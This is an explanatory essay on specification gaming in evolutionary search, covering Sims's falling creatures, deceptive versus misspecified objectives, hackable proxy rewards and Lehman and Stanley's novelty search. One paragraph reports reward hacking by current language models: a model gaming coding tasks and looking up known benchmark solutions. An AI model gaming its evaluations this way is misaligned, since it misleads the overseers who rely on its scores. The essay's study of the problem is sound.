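# Searching without a fixed objective, and whether it prevents specification gaming

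## How search by selection works and what it means to game it

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that breed solutions to a problem. A program generates a population of candidates, tests each one, keeps the better ones as parents and fills the next generation with altered copies of them. Engineers have applied it to lenses, faulty software and the gaits of legged robots, and biologists use it to study evolution in a form that is fast and easy to observe. In most engineering uses, a researcher first defines a score that determines which candidates become parents. Candidates often earn high scores in ways the researcher did not want. Some researchers have proposed searching without such a score, for reasons that at first had little to do with cheating. Their proposal raises the question of whether a search without a stated goal can still go wrong in this way.

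### The selection loop

Search by selection rests on the claim that evolution does not require living matter. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that evolution happens wherever things replicate, vary and differ in fitness. A computer program can meet all three conditions. It replicates data structures by copying them in memory and varies them by randomly changing their elements. Differences in fitness come from a selection rule, written by the programmer, that decides which structures the program copies.

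Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, built one of the best-known examples when he evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated physical world. As Sims explains in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), the program tested each creature on a task such as swimming or crossing land. In a typical population of 300, the best fifth survived, and the program copied, recombined and mutated their virtual genes to make offspring that replaced the rest. It repeated this cycle for 50 to 100 generations. Some runs produced swimmers with flippers, though Sims had specified nothing about flippers.

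A candidate's code, or genome, is what the program copies and mutates. In Sims's system, it held instructions for growing a body and for wiring the small neural network that drove the joints. The candidate's behaviour is what it does when the program runs that code, which in Sims's system was some seconds of simulated movement. Mutation changes the genome, but selection depends only on the behaviour, and many different genomes can produce the same behaviour. A behaviour descriptor is a list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a two-legged robot that the experimenter describes only by where it ends up, so a robot that walked to a spot counts the same as one that tumbled there.

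The written score is called the fitness function, or objective. Lehman and colleagues compare it to the judgement of a horse breeder who mates the fastest horses, hoping for faster foals. A researcher who wants a stable gait for a legged robot might score each controller by how far the robot travels before it falls, and the program then breeds from the controllers with the highest scores. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder would notice if a horse won by cutting across the infield, while the program measures only distance.

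### Local optima and archives

A fitness function can be pictured as a landscape where genomes one mutation apart lie next to each other and the height of the ground at each is its score. The loop moves the population uphill in small steps. A local optimum is a hilltop lower than the highest peak. Every nearby change lowers the score, so a search that keeps only the best scorers stays there. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with a two-legged robot that is meant to walk. If the score is distance, a robot that topples forward at full stretch can beat one that has just begun to shift its weight from foot to foot, and the population fills up with robots that are good at falling.

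A search often has to accept a lower score before it can reach a higher one. The same paper gives the example of the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls and releases only after the wearer pushes both fingers further in. Pushing in is a stepping stone, an intermediate solution that leads to a better one although it may score badly itself. An objective can fail to reward its stepping stones even when it gives the top score to exactly the right thing, so this fault is different from rewarding the wrong thing.

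The basic loop also keeps no record of past candidates. Once a candidate fails to reproduce, the program discards it, along with anything it might have led to. Some methods instead store earlier candidates in an archive. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, for example, rewards a candidate only for how far its behaviour is from earlier behaviours. The program compares each new candidate with its nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population, and stores it permanently if it is different enough. The archive makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already found. Some other methods also breed new candidates from the archive.

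### Specification gaming

A candidate that scores very well but is useless causes more trouble than a robot stuck at a local optimum, because its failure doesn't show in its score. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

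Krakovna and colleagues attribute the behavior to the specification and not to a malfunction, since the learning algorithm had found a high score, as it was built to do. They add that the same ingenuity produces welcome surprises, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts in its match against Lee Sedol, and that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. A high-scoring solution is an exploit because the designer wanted something else, and the code does not specify what the designer wanted.

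Sims met the problem when he tried to breed creatures that move on land. He scored each one by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, and hoped for limbs or a snake-like wriggle. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over when the simulation started. The fall turned the potential energy of their height into speed, so they counted as fast under his measure. Some also somersaulted as they came down, which kept them moving forward for longer.

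A leg helps little until body, joints and neural network work together, whereas a slightly taller tower falls slightly faster and needs no control. Each small increase in height can therefore raise the score immediately, so the population can easily evolve toward the exploit. Sims closed the loophole by letting each body collapse under gravity, with its muscles switched off, until it had settled as low as it would go, and scoring only the movement after that. The creatures that evolved included crawlers, hoppers and some that inched along like caterpillars.

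Such repairs do not always work. Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, which sometimes produced a tall tower that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Some creatures evolved a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, and kicked the foot of the pole upwards as they toppled head first. This scored nearly ten times better than before, although the creatures were not jumping.

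These stories show that exploits happen, but they are weak evidence of how often. The collection's organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and published 32 of the 90 submissions. From experience, they think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

### Goodhart's law

Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had kept a stable relationship with it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for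 control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which she took from Keith Hoskin.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a measure may seem reliable under weak optimisation and then fail once optimisation is strong enough to reach unfamiliar cases. For example, speed may have been a fair sign of locomotion in the first, random generation of block creatures, but after many generations of selection for speed, it was a sign of height instead.

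How much damage follows depends on the kind of error in the measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between goal and measure. For Sims's creatures, M would be ground speed, G the part of it that comes from real locomotion and ξ the part that comes from falling. To optimise, in this model, is to look only at candidates whose M exceeds a threshold m, and then to raise m. Suppose that G and ξ both follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c, and that G varies more than ξ. For large m, the average goal among the candidates that pass is then roughly

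E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, raising the threshold by one point raises the goal by about 0.8 points. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. The correlation between score and goal falls to zero among the top scorers, but the goal keeps rising.

They also construct an example in which extreme values of ξ are far more common than extreme values of G, and a large ξ tends to come with a small G. As the threshold rises, more of the passing candidates' score comes from the discrepancy, and the average G falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. The falling towers are more like this example, since a body that is good at falling does not need legs. The model matches them only loosely, because it draws candidates at random, while an evolutionary search builds each generation on the last. Still, it suggests that the loopholes to worry about are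 those that score higher than success does.

Specification gaming still occurs in current language models, where it is usually called reward hacking. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 attempt it in about 80 per cent of runs on an early version of one set of tasks. Rogero also reports that the software company Cursor judged that a later model achieved 63 per cent of its successes on a coding benchmark by looking up a known solution. He finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models do it more often, and no remedy yet that keeps working as capabilities grow.

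### Searching with no goal written down

Natural evolution has no fitness function of the kind Sims wrote. Selection depends on which organisms reproduce, and the process has produced new forms for billions of years. Open-ended search aims to do something similar on a computer, where a program keeps producing new and worthwhile things without a final goal. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, contrast it with directed search, in which the program optimises a formal objective that expresses the desired outcome.

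One way to build an open-ended search is to imitate natural evolution. In Tierra, a system that Thomas Ray created in the early 1990s, self-copying programs live in a shared computer memory, and survival and replication are the only goals. Ray wrote the first program by hand. Parasites then evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites. Lehman and Stanley object that Tierra and similar systems all eventually struggle to keep producing anything new, and they propose rewarding novelty directly. They concede that many of their colleagues would call a search open-ended only if it also kept producing useful adaptations.

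Sims's towers were an exploit because he scored speed but wanted locomotion. Without the speed score, falling over would be just another behavior. But a search with no written goal still selects by some rule, such as survival or novelty, and people still run it for a purpose, so there may still be something to game. Ecoffet and colleagues call the purpose the "ideal objective" and the pressures the algorithm applies the "explicit incentives". In directed search, the incentives are nearly always a direct translation of the purpose, whereas in open-ended search they are closer to a guess about which pressures will lead to something good.

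There are five main positions on the question. Lehman and Stanley would drop the objective and reward novelty alone. A second position is that this only moves the gaming from the old score to the measure of novelty. Advocates of quality-diversity search would keep an objective but look for many solutions that behave differently, storing the best found of each kind. Supporters of interactive evolution would have people, not a formula, choose the parents. Ecoffet and colleagues, including Joel Lehman, who had proposed novelty search, warn that without an objective, researchers may lose control over what the search produces.

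## Two ways an objective can fail

An objective can fail a search by being deceptive or misspecified. A deceptive objective gives the right solution the top score, but following small improvements in the score leads the search away from it. Pulling harder on a Chinese finger trap is an example, because escaping requires first pushing the fingers inward. An objective is misspecified when something the designer did not want gets the top score, as when a race rewards only finishing first and a horse wins by cutting across the infield. The two faults need different repairs, and a repair for deception can make misspecification worse.

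### Deception

The term "deception" comes from research on genetic algorithms, a branch of evolutionary search. Each genome is usually a string of bits, and crossover makes offspring by joining pieces of two parents. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) describes the underlying theory. A schema is a pattern such as 11\*\*, where an asterisk allows either value. According to the building-blocks hypothesis, the algorithm first finds low-order building blocks, which are schemas with few fixed bits that score well on average, and crossover then combines them into longer ones. In 1987 David Goldberg defined deception as a failure of this combining step. In Lehman and Stanley's summary of his definition, a problem is deceptive if combining its low-order building blocks does not lead to the best solution.

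Suppose a designer wants the four-bit string 1111 and gives it a score of 4. Every other string scores 3 minus its number of ones, so 0000 gets 3, a string with a single one gets 2, and a string with three ones gets 0. Strings that begin with 0 average 1.5, and strings that begin with 1 average about 1.1. Longer patterns also favor zeros. For example, 000\* averages 2.5 and 111\* averages 2, where \* can be either bit. In the early 1990s, Gunar Liepins and Michael Vose called a function fully deceptive if all such patterns, or schemata, lead directly away from the best string, as they do here.

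A simple climber fails on this score in the same way. At each step it tries the four possible one-bit changes, makes whichever raises the score most, and stops when none raises it. From a string with three ones, it reaches the intended string, 1111, in one change. From a string with one or two ones, the best change removes a one, and the climber ends at 0000. It reaches 1111 from only 5 of the 16 possible starts, counting 1111 itself. Exhaustive search, which scores all 16 strings and keeps the best, always finds 1111.

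Whether a score misleads also depends on the moves the search can make. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) gives a milder four-bit function in which 1111 is worth 9 and both 1100 and 0011 are worth 5. A climber that accepts only improvements stops at 1100 or 0011 if it reaches either. Crossover can produce 1111 in one step by joining the first half of 1100 to the second half of 0011.

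Lehman and Stanley use "deceptive" more loosely than Goldberg did, as they acknowledge. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the desired objective in a reasonable amount of time. This lets them apply the term to searches without bit strings or building blocks, such as evolving robots to cross a maze where heading straight for the goal leads to a dead end. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, describe the same difficulty as a reasonable objective that produces an unreasonable objective function.

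The looser definition of deception classifies problems by whether the search fails, so it reveals little about the cause. Sims's first search for locomotion did not produce walking, so it might count as deceptive under this definition, even though his speed score also rewarded something he did not want. The narrower definition requires that the highest-scoring solution be the one the designer wanted, which separates objectives that mislead the search from objectives that reward the wrong result.

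### Doubts about deception

Mitchell and colleagues objected that almost all theoretical work on genetic algorithms assumed deception was the leading cause of difficulty. They built "Royal Road" functions that reward partial progress toward the answer. In one of them, a 64-bit string earns 8 points for each completed block of eight ones, and additional points for completed pairs of blocks, halves and the whole string. They report that a function can be easy according to the theory but still hard for the algorithm.

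Forrest and Mitchell examined another surprising result. Tanese had tested a genetic algorithm on a family of functions, some of which the theory predicted would be easy. The algorithm did badly on all of them, and repeated hill-climbing did better. Forrest and Mitchell conclude that several independent factors make a search hard, and that a theory based only on deception will leave them out. One factor is sampling error, since a small population can magnify a chance difference between patterns until it loses the better one.

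Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed measuring a problem's difficulty by how closely fitness tracks distance from the solution. Their measure correctly rated some deceptive problems as easy and some non-deceptive ones as hard. Lehman and Stanley also count John Grefenstette among those who doubt that deception explains difficulty, citing his 1992 paper *Deception Considered Harmful*. They cite Darrell Whitley for the opposing view, since he concluded in 1991 that only problems with some degree of deception are challenging.

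The doubts concern genetic algorithms on bit strings, and they do not show that ambitious objectives reward the stepping stones that lead to them. They do weaken the inference that a search failed because its objective was deceptive. Lehman and Stanley reply in part by also blaming the objective for rugged landscapes and flat plateaus, since the score creates the landscape. But dropping the objective would not obviously help a search that failed because its population was too small.

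### Misspecification

Now suppose the designer still wants 1111 and scores each string by its number of ones, but a bug adds 3 points whenever the last two bits are 00. Then 1111 scores 4, and the exploit, 1100, scores 5. The climber reaches 1100 from 12 of the 16 starts and 1111 only from the four that end in 11. Exhaustive search always chooses 1100.

Better exploration therefore fixes deception but makes the effects of misspecification worse. Replacing the climber with exhaustive search raises the number of successful starts from 5 to 16 under the deceptive score, but lowers it from 4 to 0 under the buggy score. The climber reached 1111 from those four starts only because it was too weak to find the bug.

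The same thing happens outside toy examples. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a standard test in which a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learns to run. When one group improved the optimisation, the cheetah learned a cartwheeling gait that beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. The paper also cites experiments in which the written and true rewards rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the written one keeps rising.

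*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from loosely constrained environments. The designer has to rewrite a flawed reward. In a loosely constrained environment, the reward may be reasonable, but the program finds a glitch that lets it skip the challenge. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and environment together define the task. For example, the three stray points for 00 could come from a mistake in the scoring rule or a bug in the simulator that feeds it, and the climber would behave the same way in either case.

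### Hackable proxies

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats misspecification as a matter of degree: a reward is misspecified to the extent that it fails to correspond to its designer's actual preferences. Skalse and colleagues offer a sharper test. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Let J₁ use the written reward, or proxy, and J₂ the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

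J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, a change from π to π′ raises the written reward and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. Then no change in which rooms it cleans can raise its reward while lowering the owner's, so the proxy reward is unhackable. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner gets 1 point instead of 2.

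The safe version of the proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, one day in ten, earns an average of 0.1 points a day and is worth 0.1 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns no points but is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy higher, even though it is worth less to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a program can choose any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Average reward is a weighted sum over the actions a policy takes in each state, and random policies allow those weights to shift by any small amount. Unless both rewards rise and fall together under every small shift, some shift raises one and lowers the other. Limiting the choice to policies that already score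 near the top does not remove the problem.

For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the statement of this theorem by adding a condition that rules out a degenerate case.

Hackability is broader than misspecification as defined above, because it depends on how the objective ranks every pair of candidates, not only on which candidate it ranks first. The deceptive four-bit score is unhackable if 1111 is useful and every other string is equally useless, but the climber still fails from 11 starts, so an unhackable objective can be hard to search. If each additional 1 has some value, the same score is hackable because it ranks 0000 above 0111. Its best-scoring string is still the right one, so the best-scoring candidate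 under a hackable objective is not necessarily an exploit.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward gives no credit for solving climate change, but the robot is unlikely to find a solution by chance and then unlearn it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that a hackable reward may still train a beneficial policy. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to what a designer worries about. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

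### How often optimisation goes too far

With a hackable reward, the proxy can rise while the true reward falls, but this may never happen in training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often it does. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and drew two random rewards for each. One served as the true reward, and mixtures of the two served as proxies at varying distances from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward was lower at full pressure than at some earlier point.

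Random rewards in toy worlds are weak evidence about the scores that engineers write. Pan and colleagues, whose results Skalse and colleagues report, wrote proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Because they set out to study misspecified rewards, five in nine is not a general rate either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the exploitation of flawed proxies an inevitable consequence of compressed objectives, unconstrained optimisation and static evaluation, but these experiments support only the weaker claim that it is common.

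Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in true reward geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid whose corners are policies that never act at random. A reward function sets a direction, and optimisation moves the point as far as possible in that direction. If the proxy's direction is close to the true one, this movement raises both rewards at first. Once the point reaches the surface, it has to slide along faces and edges, and it may turn towards a corner where the proxy reward is higher but the true reward is lower. They use this picture to derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall. Stopping early would not help with a deceptive objective, because a search stuck at 0000 has to continue.

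In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal falls to its minimum, but this result depends on a link between the goal and the discrepancy. Earlier theory assumed the two were independent. If they are, then under Majka and El-Mhamdi's classification, a discrepancy much more prone to extremes than the goal only keeps the goal below its maximum.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when a program can choose from a large enough set of policies, any simulator that ranks them differently from reality will rank some worse policy above a better one, except in cases where all policies score the same. The mistake can be larger when the program plans further ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's probabilities are off by at most δ, a rough bound on the mistake is 100δ for a horizon of 10 steps and 10,000δ for a horizon of 100.

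### Objectives with both faults

An objective can give the wrong result the top score and also lead a local search away from what the designer wants. Strictly, such an objective is misspecified but not deceptive, because a deceptive objective gives the right result the top score. Suppose the deceptive four-bit score gave 0000 a value of 5 instead of 3. The climber would still reach 1111 from 5 of the 16 starts, and exhaustive search would always choose 0000. The designer would need to correct the value of 0000 and also search harder, because the correction alone would leave the climber failing from the other 11 starts, and searching harder alone would produce the exploit.

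Sims's speed score probably had both faults, because it gave little credit for half-formed legs and a lot for falling. He changed only the score, and once falling no longer earned much credit, the ordinary search found useful gaits.

An exploit can be a local or a global optimum, depending on whether it scores lower or higher than the intended solution. If the bug that rewards a final 00 adds 1.5 points instead of 3, then 1100 scores 3.5, which is less than the 4 points for 1111 but more than any string one change away from 1100. The climber gets stuck there if it starts from any of the four strings that end in 00, but exhaustive search finds 1111. Any bonus above 2 points makes 1100 the highest-scoring string.

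| Score, with 1111 intended | Climber reaches 1111 from | Exhaustive search finds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for 1111, otherwise 3 minus the number of ones | 5 of 16 starts | 1111 |
| The same, but 5 for 0000 | 5 of 16 starts | 0000 |
| Number of ones, plus 1.5 for a final 00 | 12 of 16 starts | 1111 |
| Number of ones, plus 3 for a final 00 | 4 of 16 starts | 1100 |

Lehman and Stanley's toppling robot is at a local optimum, so more exploration should help. Sims's towers are harder to classify, because nobody knows how fast the best legged creature in his simulator could have moved. A designer who sees only the exploit can't tell whether more search will remove it or entrench it.

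Deception can also hide an exploit. If the deceptive score is unchanged but the designer wanted 0000 all along, then 1111 is an exploit with the top score, and the climber misses it from 11 of the 16 starts. The designer would mostly see good results until someone used a search algorithm that was better at finding 1111.

### Which fault the case against objectives addresses

Lehman and Stanley's argument against objectives is about deception. They hold that novelty search is immune to deception because it ignores the objective entirely. Other remedies, such as keeping the population diverse or pursuing several objectives at once, still depend on scores that may be misleading. The argument applies even when the top score goes to the right behavior. In the maze, the robot that stands at the goal scores highest, and it has solved the maze.

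Searching for novelty leaves the problem of misspecification unsolved. The search gets no bonus for a final 00, so it neither favours nor avoids 1100. If it eventually visits all 16 strings, somebody must still pick one to use. If they use the buggy score to choose, they will pick 1100, just as exhaustive search does. To choose well, they need a correct way to recognise success, which the designer of a misspecified objective has failed to write down.

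Skalse and colleagues list possible answers to reward hacking, including restricting the available policies, limiting the optimisation, and using approaches that don't optimise a reward. Their suggestions for the last include learning by imitation and learning under explicit constraints, which both narrow what a program may do, whereas novelty search widens it. Their theorems give a reason to distrust maximising a written score, but no particular reason to use novelty instead.

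## The case for searching without an objective

Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). Their case rests on a rule of thumb that the more ambitious a goal is, the more likely local optima are to deceive a search for it. Their example is a simulated two-legged robot, which is difficult to train without first hanging it from a string. Without the string, it falls on every attempt, which hides any improvement in how it swings its legs.

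A score can guide a search towards a modest goal because the early candidates already do part of the job, and the score shows which do it better. When the goal is ambitious, the early candidates fail almost completely. The valuable ones are those that could later turn into something better, and measuring how close each candidate is to the goal gives little information about which ones those are.

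A designer could reward stepping stones by setting a series of graded tasks. Lehman and Stanley cite several researchers who have done so, but object that this takes close knowledge of the problem. The designer has to work out which intermediate solutions matter before the search has found any of them, which may be impossible for an ambitious goal. Lehman and Stanley instead propose using novelty as a proxy for stepping stones, without claiming to know which new behaviours will lead anywhere. The search breeds from the behaviours that differ most from those it has already found, so it does not discard a stepping stone for scoring badly on the objective.

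### How novelty search works

Novelty search keeps the ordinary selection loop and replaces the fitness function with a measure of novelty. The experimenter chooses a behaviour descriptor and a way to measure the distance between two of them. For each new candidate, the program finds the k most similar descriptors in the archive and the current population. The candidate's novelty, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), is its average distance from them:

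ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the candidate and μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. A high average means few earlier candidates did anything similar. If ρ exceeds a threshold, the program adds the candidate to the archive. It then breeds from the candidates with the highest novelty. It checks each candidate against the goal only so that the search can stop when one reaches it.

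Suppose the descriptor is the point where a robot stops in a maze, and the distance measure is the squared distance between two points. This example uses a k of 3 and a threshold of 6, and ignores the current population for simplicity. The archive holds the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (6, 5). The goal is at (2, 1), and a wall separates it from (1, 1). Four more robots then finish their runs, one after another.

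| Robot stops at | Squared distances to the three nearest points | Novelty | Enters the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 2, 2 | 1.7 | No |
| (5, 3) | 5, 25, 26 | 18.7 | Yes |
| (5, 4) | 1, 2, 29 | 10.7 | Yes |
| (5, 4) | 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 | No |

The first robot stops one unit from the goal, so a score for closeness would rank it highest. Novelty search gives it a low score because three earlier robots stopped nearby. The second robot stops further from the goal but gets a higher novelty score because it reached an unfamiliar part of the maze.

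The reward for reaching a place also shrinks as more robots reach it. The third robot would have scored 21 if the second had not already stopped one unit away, and the fourth scores almost nothing because it repeats the third. A fitness function would give the third and fourth robots the same score. Lehman and Stanley therefore deny that novelty search is a random walk.

### The maze experiments

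In their 2011 experiments, Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. They used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the goal.

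One version selected for fitness, defined as a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. A second selected for the novelty of the robot's stopping point, and a third gave every candidate a random score. Each version had a population of 250 and ran 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. A robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the goal.

The medium maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal. Fitness-based search and novelty search both solved it in all 40 runs, but fitness-based search took 56,334 evaluations on average and novelty search took 18,274. Random selection of parents solved it in 21 runs. In the hard maze, the search has to explore areas of much lower fitness before it can reach the goal. Novelty search solved that maze in 39 runs. Fitness-based search solved it in 3 (a later passage of the same paper gives 4), no better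 than random selection, which solved it in 4.

Random selection ignores the objective, as novelty search does, but it solved the hard maze in only about a tenth as many runs. Dropping the objective was therefore not enough to produce the improvement. The search also had to be guided by something better, which in these mazes was novelty. A misleading score can still carry some information, since fitness-based search solved the medium maze far more reliably than random selection did.

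Novelty search did not need a complete record of its past. In another 40 runs of the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest entry when the archive was full. The search solved the maze every time, in 38,324 evaluations on average, which was not significantly different from the 35,109 it had needed with an unlimited archive.

Lehman and Stanley chose the mazes because they are deceptive, so the results show that novelty can succeed where a score misleads. They are little evidence of how often scores mislead. But the finding does not depend on NEAT. According to Lehman and Stanley, Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm, and novelty alone again found solutions fastest.

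### The walking robot

Walking is a standard problem in machine learning, so it better tests whether the result extends beyond mazes drawn to be deceptive. The robot had two legs, with two degrees of freedom at each hip and one at each knee, and its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. Each trial lasted 15 simulated seconds, or until the robot fell. Researchers often make this problem easier by forcing the legs to move symmetrically or in a regular rhythm, but Lehman and Stanley did not.

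The fitness version rewarded the squared distance between the robot's starting and finishing points. The novelty version recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second and rewarded paths unlike earlier ones. Over 50 runs of each, the best robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness. The best single gait covered 13.7 metres with novelty and 6.8 metres with fitness. Only three of the 50 fitness runs produced a robot that travelled more than four metres.

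The two kinds of search also produced different kinds of gait. About 80 per cent of the novelty runs found a repeating, oscillating gait. More than 40 per cent of the fitness runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps, which Lehman and Stanley identify as local optima of the distance score.

Novelty search was less consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04 for fitness-based search. It also had more information, because its descriptor tracked the robot's path second by second while the fitness score used only the start and end points. Lehman and Stanley answer that a fitness function could not have used the whole path without favouring a particular style of walking. That is a fair defence of the design, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from ignoring distance and how much from the richer descriptor.

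### Why novelty might lead to complexity

Lehman and Stanley argued in 2008 that a search that rewards anything new need not meander endlessly through trivial variations, because the problem itself usually limits what a candidate can do. NEAT can build an unlimited number of networks, but a robot's body and the laws of physics allow far fewer behaviours. Once the search has found several ways to fall over, a robot has to stay upright to do something new.

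They also expect the search to find simple behaviours before complex ones, because NEAT starts with small networks. As the simple behaviours run out, new ones increasingly require larger networks, so complexity should rise without anyone rewarding it. They argue that the search is likely to come across a solution to the original problem along the way.

Lehman and Stanley take encouragement from a disputed argument by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. He argued that life cannot be simpler than the simplest cell able to reproduce, so random drift can make some lineages much more complex but none simpler than that minimum. The most complex organisms therefore become more complex even if selection does not favour complexity. Novelty search would speed up this drift by rewarding it. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that there is no evidence that natural evolution is explicitly a search for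 novelty.

Lehman and Stanley's experiments give only limited support to the prediction that complexity will rise. The best walking robots evolved by novelty search had networks with about 88 connections on average, compared with 273 for those evolved by fitness-based search. Lehman and Stanley suggest that novelty search therefore moves from simple to complex networks more efficiently. But the smaller networks could equally mean that novelty search is good at finding simple solutions, which is useful but isn't evidence that complexity keeps growing.

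The argument about limits also depends heavily on the problem. Novelty search usually failed when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, which let robots wander off into empty space. Even with the walls in place, they concede that complexity does not guarantee interesting behavior. After a robot has reached the goal, the search can go on producing robots that stop at slightly different points. Some of these may need complicated networks, but a human observer would see only another robot stopping somewhere else.

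### From robots to institutions

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend the argument from algorithms to society. They conclude from the novelty search results that modern life relies too much on objectives, including in how governments fund science and how schools teach children. They argue that great achievements do not come from measuring steady progress towards an ambitious goal. Harold de Vladar, in a review of the book, summarises its advice as giving up specific objectives to fulfil ambitious goals.

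A panel that funds research according to expected progress towards a stated goal resembles a fitness function. It would turn down a project that was valuable mainly because it later led to something unexpected, just as scoring robots by distance eliminated those that swung their legs and fell.

Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) gives an example from industry. Thomas Sheppard, now a member of Stanley's research team, was once an intern at a company that made synthetic diamonds and threw out batches that looked poor. He kept analysing one odd batch, and the rejected samples turned out to be the ones the company needed. The story illustrates how a stepping stone can look like failure, but it is weak evidence for a policy of studying every odd batch, because people rarely tell stories about the ones that were worthless. Such a policy would also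 leave a company less time for other work.

A more serious criticism is that planned programmes sometimes achieve very ambitious goals. In 1961 President Kennedy set the United States the goal of landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. Stanley and Lehman's argument can accommodate this example, because it applies to goals whose stepping stones nobody can identify in advance. By 1961 a rocket had already carried a person into orbit, and engineers could name many of the remaining steps, though completing them would be difficult and expensive.

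This reply protects the argument from the counterexample, but if every planned success shows that the stepping stones were visible after all, then no success can count against the thesis. The reply also makes the advice harder to use, because a funder has to judge beforehand which kind of goal it faces. The robot experiments cannot settle the matter, because a program can test 250,000 robots at little expense and check each one automatically, whereas a funding agency can fund relatively few projects and may wait decades to learn which ones mattered.

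The experiments show that rewarding novelty is the better way to make progress on some deceptive problems in simulation. Some readers have drawn a stronger conclusion. The mathematician Reuben Hersh (2015), in *Novelty Wins, "Straight Toward Objective" Loses!*, presents the experiments as showing that it is the better way to make progress towards important, difficult goals in general.

### Limits that Lehman and Stanley accept

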